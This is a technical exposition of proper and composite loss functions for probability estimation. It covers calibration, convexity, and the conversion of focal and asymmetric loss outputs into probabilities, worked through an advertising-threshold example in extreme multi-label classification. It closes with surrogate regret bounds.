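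Williamson and colleagues state the theorem for continuous losses, and the first half of the proof needs continuity. For example, if we add 1 to both penalties of squared loss at q = 0.3, the modified loss is still classification-calibrated at every threshold, because estimates close to 0.3 have the same penalties as before. But it is not proper, because reporting 0.3 no longer minimises the expected loss when η is 0.3. Nobody trains on such a loss, so the exception doesn't matter in practice.

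The same theorem holds for composite losses with a smooth, invertible link, since the link only relabels the estimates.

For a single threshold, calibration depends on the weight function near that threshold. Suppose a proper loss has no weight on thresholds below 0.1. For an advert with η = 0.01, an estimate of 0.09 has zero regret, because the regret counts only thresholds between the two numbers. Minimising this loss can therefore leave the estimate on the wrong side of the agency's threshold of 0.04. By Reid and Williamson's corollary, a proper loss is classification-calibrated at c exactly when w(c) is not zero.

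Taken literally, the condition w(c) > 0 is slightly too strict. The weight function w(c) = (c − ½)² is zero at one half and positive everywhere else, so the loss is strictly proper and, by the theorem, classification-calibrated at one half too. Calibration at c requires some weight on thresholds arbitrarily close to c on both sides. If the weight function is continuous, w(c) > 0 is enough.

For proper composite margin losses, the condition for calibration at one half reduces to φ'(0) < 0, a well-known test in the classification literature. Tan and Zhang (2021), in *On Loss Functions and Regret Bounds for Multi-category Classification*, distinguish Fisher probability consistency, which a proper loss achieves, from Fisher classification consistency, which hinge loss also achieves. The first implies the second, but not the reverse.

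### When a composite loss is convex

A function is convex if its slope never falls as its input rises. A sum of convex functions is convex, so if each item's loss is convex in the score and the score is linear in the parameters, every local minimum of the total training loss is a global minimum. In a neural network the score is not linear in all the parameters, so this guarantee does not apply to training the whole network. It still holds for the vectors that the model stores for each label, as long as the rest of the network stays fixed.

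Properness guarantees that the conditional risk for any one item falls until the score reaches ψ(η) and rises afterwards, but it does not guarantee convexity. Functions with a single minimum can add up to one with several, so an average over many items may still have bad local minima.

Reid and Williamson work out exactly which composite losses are convex. The slope of ℓ_1 is −(1 − q)ρ(q) and the slope of ℓ_0 is q ρ(q). Both slopes must never fall as q rises. So (1 − q)ρ(q) must never rise with q, and q ρ(q) must never fall. Differentiating and dividing by ρ(q) gives their condition:

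−1/q ≤ w'(q)/w(q) − ψ''(q)/ψ'(q) ≤ 1/(1 − q), for all q between 0 and 1

The middle term is the relative rate at which ρ changes. If ρ is constant, the middle term is zero and the condition holds automatically. This happens when ψ'(q) = w(q), up to a constant factor. Buja and colleagues call the link with this slope the canonical link. Every proper loss combined with its canonical link is convex, and the slope of the loss takes its simplest form:

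slope = q − y, where y is 1 if the label is present and 0 if it is absent

For log loss, w(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)). The function with this slope is ln(q/(1 − q)), so the logit is the canonical link for log loss. This is one reason log loss and the sigmoid work well together. For squared loss, w is 1 and the canonical link is ψ(q) = q, so the score is the estimate.

With the canonical link of squared loss, a linear model can again output −0.3 or 1.2, neither of which is a probability. The same problem arises whenever the total weight is finite at either end. The agency's weights (1 − c)^23 have the canonical link −(1 − q)^24/24, whose values lie between −0.042 and 0, and scores outside this range correspond to no probability. Williamson and colleagues note in passing that canonical links have such problems with their domain. Log loss and boosting loss avoid this problem because their weights grow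 fast enough near 0 and 1 for the scores to cover all real numbers.

Reid and Williamson also gave a simpler test for convexity, which is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose that the score is the estimate q itself, and scale the weights so that w(½) = 1. For a convex loss, the weight at 0.04 must then lie between 0.52 and 12.5. Squared loss has a weight of 1 there and log loss 6.5, but boosting loss has 16.6, so it is not convex in q. Reid and Williamson stated that any loss whose weights stay within such limits at every threshold is convex. Williamson and colleagues corrected this in 2016, because a weight function can stay within the limits and still rise or fall too steeply in places. The correction does not affect the condition on w'/w and ψ''/ψ' above.

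A drawback of convexity is that no convex proper loss is robust to random errors in the training labels, as Reid and Williamson show in an appendix. This is a concern when there are a million labels and nobody has checked each one against every item.

### Squared loss through a sigmoid

The most natural way to get valid estimates out of squared loss is to pass the score through a sigmoid first. The result is a proper composite loss, since squared loss is proper and the sigmoid is the inverse of a link. But the logit is not the canonical link for squared loss. Its slope is ψ'(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)), so ρ(q) = q(1 − q), and the slopes of the partial losses are

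ℓ_1'(v) = −q(1 − q)² and ℓ_0'(v) = q²(1 − q)

ℓ_1 is convex only if q(1 − q)² never increases with q. Its derivative, (1 − q)(1 − 3q), is positive when q is below 1/3, so ℓ_1 is not convex there. By symmetry, ℓ_0 is not convex when q is above 2/3.

In extreme classification nearly every estimate is below 1/3, where convexity fails. The gradient is a bigger problem. The table compares (1 − q)ρ(q), which measures how strongly a positive example pushes the score up, for several combinations of loss and link. The boosting loss is scaled as in the earlier table.

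| Proper loss | Link | ρ(q) | Push from a positive example | Push at q = 0.001 | Convex in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | logit | 1 | 1 − q | 0.999 | yes |
| Squared | ψ(q) = q | 1 | 1 − q | 0.999 | yes |
| Squared | logit | q(1 − q) | q(1 − q)² | 0.000998 | no |
| Boosting | half the logit | 2/√(q(1 − q)) | 2√((1 − q)/q) | 63.2 | yes |
| Weights (1 − c)^23 | logit | q(1 − q)^24 | q(1 − q)^25 | 0.000975 | no |

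With squared loss and a sigmoid, a positive example has almost no effect on the model when its predicted probability is near zero, which is when the model is most wrong about it. Consider a label that applies to eight items in a million, the average frequency in Amazon-670K. A model that has learned only this frequency gives the label a score of about −11.7 on every item. Suppose training then uses a single positive example and changes its score directly, in steps equal to the slope of the loss. The estimated probability reaches one half after about 13 steps under log loss, compared with about 125,000 under squared loss with a sigmoid.

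The minimum is still in the right place, because negative examples produce even smaller gradients than positive ones when q is small. Training would reach it if run indefinitely, but a real run stops after a limited number of passes, and a tail label with four positive examples gets only four useful gradients in each pass.

This slowness comes from the pairing of loss and link. Squared loss with its canonical link gives as strong a gradient as log loss does. With a sigmoid, the agency's custom weights have the same weakness as squared loss, and neither of their partial losses is convex. Anyone designing a loss for low thresholds therefore has to choose the link as carefully as the weights.

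Convexity does not ensure fast training either. With the canonical link, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the score is 1/w(q). For log loss this is q(1 − q), which is about 0.001 when the estimate q is 0.001. The loss is therefore nearly flat for rare labels, and ordinary gradient steps correct small errors in their estimates slowly. Williamson and colleagues point out that only squared loss has constant curvature under its canonical link.

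### Whether any proper loss is best

The linear models in the previous section illustrate that the choice between proper losses matters when a model cannot reproduce η everywhere. Reid and Williamson (2009) argue in the first version of their paper that it matters only then. If the model can return any estimate for any item, one can minimise the expected loss separately for each item, and every strictly proper loss leads to η.

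Their argument concerns the expected loss, which nobody can compute. On a finite training set, an unrestricted model would return 1 for every label that was present and 0 for every other, whatever the proper loss, and would be useless on new items. Anyone who trains on real data therefore has to restrict the model, by limiting its size, penalising large parameters or stopping early. The choice of loss matters when the model is restricted, and in practice it always is, though the restriction may be weak for flexible models.

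When the model is restricted, the better choice of proper loss can depend on the problem. Reid and Williamson judge a training loss by how well the fitted model does on the loss the user cares about, such as the cost of errors at one threshold. They give an example with two convex proper losses and two problems, in which each loss leads to the better model on one of the problems.

Models A and B from the previous section are another example of this. If the model class contained only these two, training on squared loss would select A and training on log loss would select B. Both losses are convex with their canonical links, and each model is better than the other for some advertisers.

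Based on such examples, Reid and Williamson conjecture that for every convex proper loss, another does better on some combination of model class and data. No proof or refutation seems to have appeared. In 2016, Williamson and colleagues still listed as open the wider question of how knowledge of the model class should influence the design of a loss.

The answer can differ under a narrower criterion. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) shows that, for linear predictors of limited size, hinge loss gives essentially the best guarantee on the misclassification rate of any convex loss. This does not settle the conjecture, because the criterion does not measure the quality of probability estimates and hinge loss is not a proper composite loss.

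More recent work takes the restricted model as given and chooses the weights to match the application. Zellinger (2024), in *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, studies the problem of estimating how much more common an item is in one population than in another. The usual method trains a classifier to tell the two populations apart and converts its estimated probability q into the ratio q/(1 − q). Common losses such as logistic loss put more weight on getting small ratios right, although many applications depend on the large ones. Zellinger uses Reid and Williamson's results to work out which composite losses correspond to a given weighting of the errors, and which of them are convex.

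In one illustration, the true ratio is a step function and the model can only fit a parabola. Even with unlimited data, the fitted parabola depends on the loss, and losses that put more weight on large ratios fit them better. Zellinger then used the new losses to help choose settings for 11 deep learning methods that adapt a model to new data, on 484 tasks with text, images and sensor signals. The new losses led to higher average accuracy on two of three datasets with one selection procedure, and on all three with another. These gains suggest that the choice of w still matters for large neural networks.

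### Several exclusive classes

Everything so far concerns one label that is either present or absent, but some problems have several classes of which exactly one applies, such as the language of a document. The label probability and the estimate q then each become a list of probabilities that add up to 1. There is one partial loss for each class, and a loss is proper if predicting the true list minimises the expected penalty.

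Williamson and colleagues show that most of the theory still holds with more than two outcomes. Savage's account carries over, with a concave surface in place of the concave curve H and tangent planes in place of tangent lines. They also reduce the test for properness to the case of two outcomes. A loss is proper if and only if it is proper when restricted to every straight line between two lists of probabilities on the edge of the range. It follows that the risk of a proper loss never falls as the estimate moves away from the truth in a straight line. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Vernet, Williamson and Reid also give a version of the first-order condition, in which the slopes of the partial losses, weighted by the true probabilities, sum to zero at those probabilities.

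With more than two classes, a single number can no longer serve as the threshold. Williamson and colleagues instead use a list c with one positive entry for each class and choose the class with the largest p_i/c_i, where p_i is the probability of class i. With c = (0.35, 0.20, 0.45) and probabilities (0.40, 0.25, 0.35), the ratios are 1.14, 1.25 and 0.78, so the rule picks the second class although the first is more probable. With equal entries in c, it picks the most probable class. As in the two-class theorem on calibration, a continuous loss is strictly proper if and only if it is classification-calibrated at every such c.

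Composite losses also extend to more than two classes. If a continuous loss on scores has a proper composite form, the proper loss inside it is unique. Every smooth proper loss still has a canonical link that makes the composite loss convex. For log loss with n classes, this link is v_i = ln(p_i/p_n), which compares each class with the last one. Solving for the probabilities gives the softmax function, in which p_i is proportional to e^(v_i) and the score of the last class is fixed at 0. For each class, the slope of the loss in its score is again the estimated probability minus the outcome.

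With two classes, a proper loss is a weighted sum of elementary decision costs ℓ_c, and the weight function w(c) describes it completely. The Bayes risk of each ℓ_c is a tent with its peak at c. No such weight function can describe every proper loss for three or more classes. With three classes, the Bayes risk is a surface over a triangle, and the elementary surfaces can have folds in arbitrarily complicated patterns. Williamson and colleagues prove that these elementary losses can approximate every proper loss as closely as desired, so a list of them would be no simpler than a list of all proper losses.

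One can still build useful losses from pairs of classes. Williamson and colleagues take a proper two-outcome loss for each pair. When class j is the true one, the penalty is the sum, over every other class i, of the two-outcome penalty for the estimate q_j/(q_i + q_j), and the resulting loss is proper. With log loss for the pairs and softmax applied to the scores v, the penalty becomes the sum of ln(1 + e^(v_i − v_j)) over the other classes, which compares the true class with each other class separately. Tan and Zhang obtain the same pairwise loss by another route and distinguish it from the usual multiclass log loss, which compares the true class with all the others at once.

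In extreme multi-label classification, labels are not mutually exclusive. Several adverts on one page can each get a click, for example. A system that treats each label as its own yes-or-no problem can use the full two-outcome theory, including the weights on thresholds, whereas one that applies softmax across all the labels can use only the parts that extend to more than two classes.

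## Common training losses put to the test

The link formula from the previous section needs only the slopes of the two partial losses, so it applies to any smooth training loss. For exponential loss it gave the inverse link 1/(1 + e^(−2v)). Using the ordinary sigmoid instead gives a probability whose odds are the square root of the true odds, η/(1 − η), so an advert with odds of 1 to 10,000 appears to have odds of 1 to 100. Doubling every score before applying the sigmoid removes the error and needs no extra data.

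### Squared hinge and hinge loss

DiSMEC, an extreme classifier that trains a separate linear model for each label, uses squared hinge loss:

ℓ_1(v) = max(0, 1 − v)² and ℓ_0(v) = max(0, 1 + v)²

Between −1 and 1, the slopes of ℓ_1 and ℓ_0 are −2(1 − v) and 2(1 + v), so the link formula gives q = (1 + v)/2. Above 1, the slope of ℓ_1 is zero, so q = 1. Below −1, the slope of ℓ_0 is zero, so q = 0. The inverse link is therefore (1 + v)/2, clipped to the range [0, 1]. Substituting v = 2q − 1 turns the partial losses into 4(1 − q)² and 4q², which is squared loss again, with the same weight on every threshold.

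An ordinary sigmoid converts these scores into poor probability estimates. A perfectly trained model, meaning one that minimises the conditional risk for every item, gives −1 to an advert that nobody clicks, and the sigmoid turns −1 into 0.27. The agency with a threshold of 0.04 would therefore buy space for every advert. With the correct link, probabilities between 0 and 0.04 correspond to scores between −1 and −0.92. An error of 0.1 in the score moves the estimate by 0.05, which is more than the whole threshold, so even with the correct link, small score errors matter in the range where extreme classification needs precision.

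Plain hinge loss drops the squares, so ℓ_1(v) = max(0, 1 − v) and ℓ_0(v) = max(0, 1 + v). Between −1 and 1 the slopes are −1 and 1, and the link formula gives one half for every score in this range. Hinge loss is absolute error in other units here, so its best score is −1 when η is below one half and 1 when η is above. An advert with η = 0.49 and one with η = 0.00001 both have a best score of −1, so the score shows only whether η is above or below one half, and no conversion can recover more.

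### Focal loss

Focal loss comes from object detection, where almost every candidate region of an image is background. It multiplies log loss by a factor that shrinks when the model is already nearly right. Write s for the sigmoid of the score, to keep it apart from the estimate q. Then

ℓ_1 = −(1 − s)^γ ln s and ℓ_0 = −s^γ ln(1 − s)

Focal loss with γ = 0 is log loss. With γ = 2, an absent label with an output of 0.1 contributes a hundredth as much as it does under log loss.

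People usually read s as the probability. To test this, differentiate both partial losses with respect to s. (Using s instead of v multiplies both slopes by the same factor, which cancels in the link formula.) For γ = 2 and s = 0.70, the slope of ℓ_0 is 3.319 and the slope of ℓ_1 is −0.343, so

q = 3.319 / (3.319 + 0.343) = 0.906

A perfectly trained model therefore outputs 0.70 for a label whose true probability is about 0.91. In a similar example from *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (2024), a combination of features occurs 100 times in the training data, 80 of them positive, and focal loss is lowest at an output of about 0.62.

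Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero, but that it is classification-calibrated, so minimising it still leads to the most probable class. With two outcomes, the output that minimises the loss is always closer to one half than η is, unless η is 0, ½ or 1. They call this underconfidence, but for a rare label it means overestimating the chance that the label applies. An advert with η = 0.001 gets an output of 0.073, and every advert with η above about 0.00017 exceeds the agency's threshold of 0.04.

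When the model applies softmax to many exclusive classes, focal loss can instead push very small probabilities even lower. Shah, Cardone and Dytso (2026) prove this in *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy*, and also prove that it never happens with two outcomes. Suppose ten classes share almost all the probability equally and an eleventh has one chance in a million. With γ = 2, the best output for the eleventh class is about 18% below its true probability. With one sigmoid per label, the same loss would inflate that probability to several thousand times its true value.

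### Asymmetric loss

Focal loss shrinks the contribution of positives as well as negatives, which is awkward when positives are scarce. Ben-Baruch, Ridnik and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric Loss For Multi-Label Classification*, gave the two partial losses different exponents. Their best setting on the image dataset MS-COCO has an exponent of 0 for positives, which leaves ordinary log loss, and 4 for negatives:

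ℓ_1 = −ln s and ℓ_0 = −s⁴ ln(1 − s)

Under asymmetric loss, the link formula gives η = 0.0018 at an output of 0.20, about a hundredth of the output. The gap comes from how hard each example pushes the score. Under log loss, a positive example at this output pushes the score up with strength 0.8 and a negative pushes it down with strength 0.2. The pushes cancel when there are four negatives for each positive, a positive frequency of 0.2, matching the output. Under asymmetric loss, the positive still pushes with strength 0.8, but the negative pushes with strength 0.0015, so it takes about 550 negatives to balance one positive.

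The same reasoning applies to any loss. Reid and Williamson's condition implies that, in a proper composite loss, the sizes of the gradients from a positive and a negative are in the ratio (1 − q) to q, where q is the probability that the output represents. Weakening the gradient from negatives at a given output therefore changes the probability that the output represents.

The full version of the loss also subtracts a margin m, usually 0.05, from the output of an absent label and replaces negative results with zero. Absent labels with an output below 0.05 then add nothing to the loss or its gradient. But if a label applies even once in a million visits, the loss on that visit pushes its output up, so the output that minimizes its expected loss is above 0.05. The table gives the sigmoid output of a perfectly trained model for several true probabilities.

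| True probability η | Exponential loss | Focal loss, γ = 2 | Asymmetric loss, no margin | Asymmetric loss, margin 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000008 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The first row is the average label frequency in Amazon-670K. Under asymmetric loss, with or without the margin, even a label with this probability gets an output above the agency's threshold of 0.04. Without the margin, an output of 0.5 corresponds to η = 0.19, so a user who predicts every label with an output above 0.5 is applying a threshold of 0.19 to η.

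### Converting the outputs back

Every column of the table rises with η, so it might be possible to undo the distortion by finding the η that matches a given value. This works for focal loss. The ratio of the slopes is strictly monotonic in the score, so the loss is proper composite with a link other than the logit, and the link formula converts scores to probabilities. Focal loss is improper when the sigmoid is used for that conversion instead.

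Tuning γ in focal loss mostly changes the link. With γ = 2, the weight function of the underlying proper loss is 22% of log loss's at a threshold of 0.5 and 40% at 0.001, so the relative emphasis on different thresholds changes by less than a factor of two over this range, while the link changes much more.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues derived the conversion for any number of classes. It has no parameters to fit and never changes which class ranks first. On synthetic data with three classes and known probabilities, it reduced the estimation error almost to zero, while temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one fitted number, left a large error. On real images, with a large network, the conversion reduced calibration error on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, but increased it on CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset of everyday objects. The conversion became less effective as they reduced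 the training data or enlarged the network.

Their explanation is that the conversion assumes a model that has reached the minimum of the expected loss, and a large network trained on limited data usually has not. Such networks tend to be overconfident, whereas focal loss pulls outputs towards one half, so the two errors can cancel. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the γ with the lowest calibration error was 0 for a small network, 1 for a medium one and 2 for the largest, and it rose to 3 when the largest network had only a tenth of the data. This helps to explain why people use focal loss to improve calibration, and *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) counts it among the most popular training-time methods for doing so. But the best γ depends on the network and the amount of data, so a value that works for one label may be wrong for another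 with a hundredth of the examples.

*Calm Composite Losses* (Bao and Charoenphakdee, 2025) extends the repair to a wider class of losses. It shows that several losses whose ordinary outputs are not valid probability estimates are still strictly proper composite with suitable links. Any loss that meets a condition called calmness has a strictly proper composite form, and the paper gives the general form of the inverse link. The result covers focal loss, as Shah and colleagues note. The paper also relates the inverse link to a Bregman projection, which finds the nearest point in a set when a Bregman divergence measures the distance.

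With two outcomes, the slope ratio largely determines whether a loss has a link. Hinge loss has none because its ratio is constant between −1 and 1. Asymmetric loss has a link when it has no margin. With a margin of 0.05, the slope of ℓ_0 is zero for every output below 0.05, so the formula gives all of those outputs a probability of zero. *Towards Calibrated Multi-label Deep Neural Networks* (Cheng and Vasconcelos, 2024) proves that the conversion from outputs to probabilities is one-to-one if and only if the margin is zero.

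Real networks do output values below 0.05, and the conversion turns them all into zeros, erasing any information their order carried. Cheng and Vasconcelos measured the effect on four image datasets with two networks each. In seven of the eight cases, the conversion lowered ranking accuracy by less than one percentage point. In the eighth, the quality of the label ranking within each image fell from 85.0% to 52.8%.

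### An asymmetric loss that is strictly proper

Cheng and Vasconcelos therefore redesigned the loss. They choose the partial losses as functions of the score and then compute the link that makes the pair proper. With their settings, the partial losses are

ℓ_1(v) = ln(1 + e^(−v)) and ℓ_0(v) = ⅕ ln(1 + e^(3(v − 1)))

The positive part is ordinary logistic loss. The negative part is smaller, starts to rise later and fades faster as the score falls. Both are convex in the score. Writing σ for the sigmoid, the link formula gives

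q = 0.6 σ(3(v − 1)) / (0.6 σ(3(v − 1)) + σ(−v))

(The paper prints this with the signs inside both sigmoids reversed, which would turn high scores into low probabilities.) A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.054, and the agency's threshold of 0.04 corresponds to a score of about −0.09. Negatives still push a given score down less than under logistic loss, but the link now accounts for this, so the loss is strictly proper.

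A convolutional network and a vision transformer were trained on each dataset. The table shows results for the convolutional network on MS-COCO, which has 80 labels and an average of 2.9 per image. Mean average precision measures how well the model ranks images for each label, averaged over labels. The calibration error is the average gap between estimated probabilities and observed frequencies.

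| Loss | Mean average precision (%) | Average calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 72.2 | 8.2 |
| Focal | 74.8 | 20.1 |
| Focal, converted | 74.8 | 11.1 |
| Asymmetric | 77.5 | 30.6 |
| Asymmetric, converted | 77.0 | 15.0 |
| Strictly proper asymmetric | 77.8 | 5.3 |
| Strictly proper asymmetric, with pair term | 77.7 | 4.2 |

In all eight cases, the new loss stayed within a point of asymmetric loss on this ranking measure, and its average calibration error was between 4.3% and 6.1%, against 23% to 32% for asymmetric loss. Its calibration error was also lower than that of binary cross-entropy every time. Both of those losses are strictly proper, so properness alone can't explain the difference, which may come from the way the new link changes training on limited data.

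The last row adds a penalty on pairs of labels, one present and one absent. It trains the model's implied probability that the present label applies, given that exactly one of the two does. This gives more constraints per image and reduced the calibration error further, to 2.1% for the transformer on MS-COCO. Scaling it up would be hard, because an average item in Amazon-670K would have about 3.65 million such pairs.

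No dataset in the experiment has more than 80 labels, so it provides little evidence about labels with four positive examples. The main comparison also leaves out models trained with cross-entropy or asymmetric loss and then recalibrated on held-out data, which is the obvious alternative that needs less computation.

The distorted outputs can also harm rankings when a query combines several labels. For example, a user might search for pictures with both an apple and a fork. If the labels are independent, a picture where each has probability 0.5 contains both with probability 0.25, while a picture where the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2 contains both with probability 0.18. A perfect model trained with asymmetric loss without a margin outputs 0.64 for both labels in the first picture, and 0.88 and about 0.5 in the second. The products are 0.41 and 0.44, so the worse match ranks first. In Cheng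 and Vasconcelos's retrieval test, with queries of two to five wanted or unwanted labels, asymmetric loss did much worse than binary cross-entropy, and it fell further behind the new loss as queries got longer.

### Why people still use improper losses

An increasing distortion shared by all labels doesn't change the ranking of items for a single label or the top k labels of one item. Most benchmarks for multi-label classification measure this kind of ranking, and improper losses have done well on them. Ben-Baruch and colleagues reported a mean average precision on MS-COCO of 84.0% with cross-entropy, 85.1% with focal loss and 86.6% with asymmetric loss. Focal loss with a fixed weight for positives reached only 85.3%. On Open Images, which has nine million training images, the average over labels rose from 92.0% to 92.8%, and the average over all predictions pooled together rose from 84.8%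 to 86.3%.

They argue that negatives dominate training. MS-COCO has about 27 absent labels for each present one, and an average label in Amazon-670K has about 123,000 negative items for each positive. They worry that the network learns features that recognise absence and neglects those that recognise presence. *SIDE* (2025) gives the same reason for using asymmetric loss, and *Neural Prime Sieves* (2026) applies the loss with its original settings to a problem about prime numbers.

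One part of the argument conflicts with probability estimation. Ben-Baruch and colleagues compare a model's average confidence on positives with that on negatives, and treat a large gap as a sign of poor training. But a rare label with uninformative features should produce a gap. If a label applies to 4% of images and nothing in the image helps predict it, the correct estimate is 0.04 for every image. Confidence is then 4% on positives and 96% on negatives, and a model can close this gap only by giving wrong probabilities.

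The ranking gains are real, but they must come from how a limited network learns from limited data rather than from the minimiser of the loss, because a perfect model trained with cross-entropy also ranks every label correctly. Their size therefore varies with the set-up. On MS-COCO, asymmetric loss gained 2.6 points over cross-entropy in Ben-Baruch and colleagues' experiments, and 5.3 and 6.3 points with Cheng and Vasconcelos's two networks. The results of the strictly proper version suggest that a loss can be proper and still give the gain, at least with a few dozen labels.

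Other work is less encouraging about both focal loss and new proper losses. Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026) write in *Towards Accurate and Calibrated Classification* that variants of focal loss reduce overconfidence but typically also reduce accuracy. *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) tested new strictly proper losses and found them close to cross-entropy or slightly better in several cases, but not consistently better than specialised methods for rare classes.

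Some improper losses can also be justified when the training data are corrupted. *Being Properly Improper*, by Sypherd, Nock and Sankar, points out that training with a proper loss learns the probabilities of the data it receives, which are the wrong ones if the data are corrupted. When annotators miss half of the correct labels at random, for example, a strictly proper loss leads to η/2 instead of η. An improper loss can compensate only if its distortion matches the corruption, and the exponent 4 was not chosen to do that.

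### Contrastive losses

Many recent systems represent items and labels as vectors and train them with a contrastive loss, which compares the score of a present label with the scores of absent ones. A common form has, for each present label j, the penalty

−ln(e^(v_j) / Σ_i e^(v_i))

where the sum runs over j and the labels it competes with. Adding the same number to all the scores of an item multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor and leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore cannot determine the level of the scores, and without a level there is no threshold.

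If the sum runs over every label, the expected loss for an item is lowest when each label's share, e^(v_j) / Σ_i e^(v_i), equals η_j divided by the sum of the item's label probabilities. If three adverts have click probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 on the bicycle page and 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001 on another page, their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on both. The agency can rank the adverts on each page and weigh them by the value of a click, since the ratios are right. But it can't tell from these shares that the first advert is worth buying on one page and not on the other.

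In practice the sum usually covers only a sample of labels, often those of other items in the same training batch. Popular labels appear more often as competitors in the batch, which lowers their scores and also distorts the ratios. Triplet losses require only that a present label score higher than an absent one by some margin, and are not designed to estimate ratios.

*Is Softmax Loss all you need?* (2026) evaluates losses of the softmax family by their consistency with classification and ranking metrics, which require only a correct order. To decide whether to leave a slot empty, the agency also needs a model that turns the contrastive scores into probabilities, fitted to records of clicks and non-clicks.

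## From excess training loss to errors at a threshold

A strictly proper loss yields the true probability η only at its exact minimum, which real training does not reach. The remaining regret under the training loss is the excess loss. The agency wants to know how much money a given excess loss can cost it when it compares the estimates with its thresholds.

A surrogate regret bound converts the excess training loss into an upper limit on the regret of a later decision. Bao and Takatsu (2024), in *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order*, prove that a proper loss is strictly proper if and only if it has a bound under which the distance between q and η shrinks to zero as the excess loss does.

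### Strongly proper losses

Even under a strictly proper loss, the distance can shrink slowly as the excess loss falls. For example, the weight function w(c) = (c − ½)² gives a strictly proper loss under which an estimate of 0.6 for a label with η = 0.5 has a regret of only 0.000025, compared with 0.005 under squared loss.

Agarwal (2012), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, defines a stronger property that excludes such cases. For a number λ > 0, a loss is λ-strongly proper if, for every η and q,

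regret(η, q) ≥ (λ/2)(η − q)²

For a smooth proper loss, this is equivalent to w(c) ≥ λ at every threshold. The regret is the integral of |η − c| w(c) over the thresholds between η and q. The integral of |η − c| alone is (η − q)²/2, so if w is at least λ, the regret is at least λ(η − q)²/2. Conversely, the regret for small errors is about ½w(η)(q − η)², so the inequality fails near any η where w(η) is below λ. Agarwal proves the general version, in which the conditional Bayes risk H must be λ-strongly concave, meaning that it bends at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative −λ.

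For log loss, w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)). The product c(1 − c) is largest at c = ½, where it is ¼, so w is never below 4 and log loss is 4-strongly proper. Its regret is therefore at least 2(η − q)², which is a form of Pinsker's inequality from information theory. With η = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the bound is 0.08 and the actual regret is 0.0823.

The constant for squared loss depends on how one scales it, as the table shows.

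| Loss | Penalty when the label is present | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Log | −ln q | 4 |
| Exponential (boosting) | √((1 − q)/q) | 4 |
| Squared, halved | (1 − q)²/2 | 1 |
| Squared | (1 − q)² | 2 |
| Squared, in the scale of squared hinge loss | 4(1 − q)² | 8 |
| Spherical | 1 − q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) | 1 |

Rescaling a loss multiplies λ and the excess by the same factor. Only their ratio matters in what follows, so a larger λ does not in itself make a better loss. (Agarwal's text twice gives 4 for squared loss, but the paper's table and bounds use 8 and 2.)

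### From the loss to the decision

For one item and a threshold c, a wrong decision has regret |η − c|, as shown in the first section, and a right decision has zero regret. The decision is wrong only if c lies between η and q, in which case |η − c| ≤ |η − q|. The decision regret is therefore always at most |η − q|.

Now average over items. The square of a mean is never larger than the mean of the squares, so the mean of |η − q| is at most the square root of the mean of (η − q)². Strong properness then limits each (η − q)² to 2/λ times the regret on that item. Together these steps give

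mean decision regret ≤ mean |η − q| ≤ √((2/λ) × excess loss)

Suppose the excess log loss, computed with natural logarithms, is 0.02 nats. With λ = 4, the mean error is at most √(0.01) = 0.1. The bound is almost exact when probabilities are near one half. For example, if a label has η = 0.5 on every item and the model always returns 0.6, the excess is 0.0204 nats and the error is 0.1.

The right-hand side does not depend on the threshold c, so the agency can choose c after training and can even use a different one for each page. The agency's two costs sum to 50 cents, so a decision regret of 0.1 is 5 cents per display.

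The bound limits only the average squared error, so some pages can have much larger errors. With an excess of 0.02, the mean squared error is at most 0.01, which allows errors of 0.2 on a quarter of the pages. The bound also assumes that the estimate is computed with the loss's own link. It doesn't apply to a model trained with focal loss if the agency reads the model's sigmoid output as a probability.

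The excess loss in the bound cannot be observed directly, because a test set estimates the full expected loss, which includes the unknown Bayes risk. For log loss the Bayes risk is never negative, so the expected loss is an upper limit on the excess, though often a loose one. If one model's expected loss is 0.01 lower than another's, the worse model has an excess of at least 0.01, but the better model's excess remains unknown.

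Similar bounds exist for label trees, F-measure and top-k rules.

### Whether the square root can be improved

The square root makes the bound shrink slowly. Reducing the excess a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 0.0002, lowers the limit on the mean error only tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01. Bao showed in *Proper Losses, Moduli of Convexity, and Surrogate Regret Bounds* that for several popular losses, including log loss, squared loss and exponential loss, no bound on |η − q| can shrink faster than the square root of the excess. Bao and Takatsu extended the result to a broad class of strictly proper losses, which includes every strongly proper loss with a continuous H. Strongly proper losses therefore already have the best possible rate.

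The regret for a small error is roughly proportional to the square of the error wherever w(η) is finite, so halving the error divides the regret by about four. For the regret to shrink in proportion to the error itself, w would have to be infinite at η, and it cannot be infinite at every probability.

The weight can, however, be infinite at one chosen probability. Suppose the agency will always use a threshold of 0.04 and adds a point mass of 1 to the weight there. Any estimate strictly on the wrong side of 0.04 then has an excess loss of at least |η − 0.04|, which is the decision regret. The decision regret is therefore at most the excess loss, with no square root.

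Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*, developed this idea for every decision problem with finitely many options. Earlier losses with linear bounds were either non-smooth, like hinge loss, or non-convex in the score, which makes them harder to optimise. Frongillo and Waggoner had proved that a locally smooth and strongly convex loss must have a square-root bound. Cao and colleagues take a strongly convex function, such as negative entropy, and add the negative Bayes risk of the decision problem. The resulting loss is convex and smooth, and has a linear bound.

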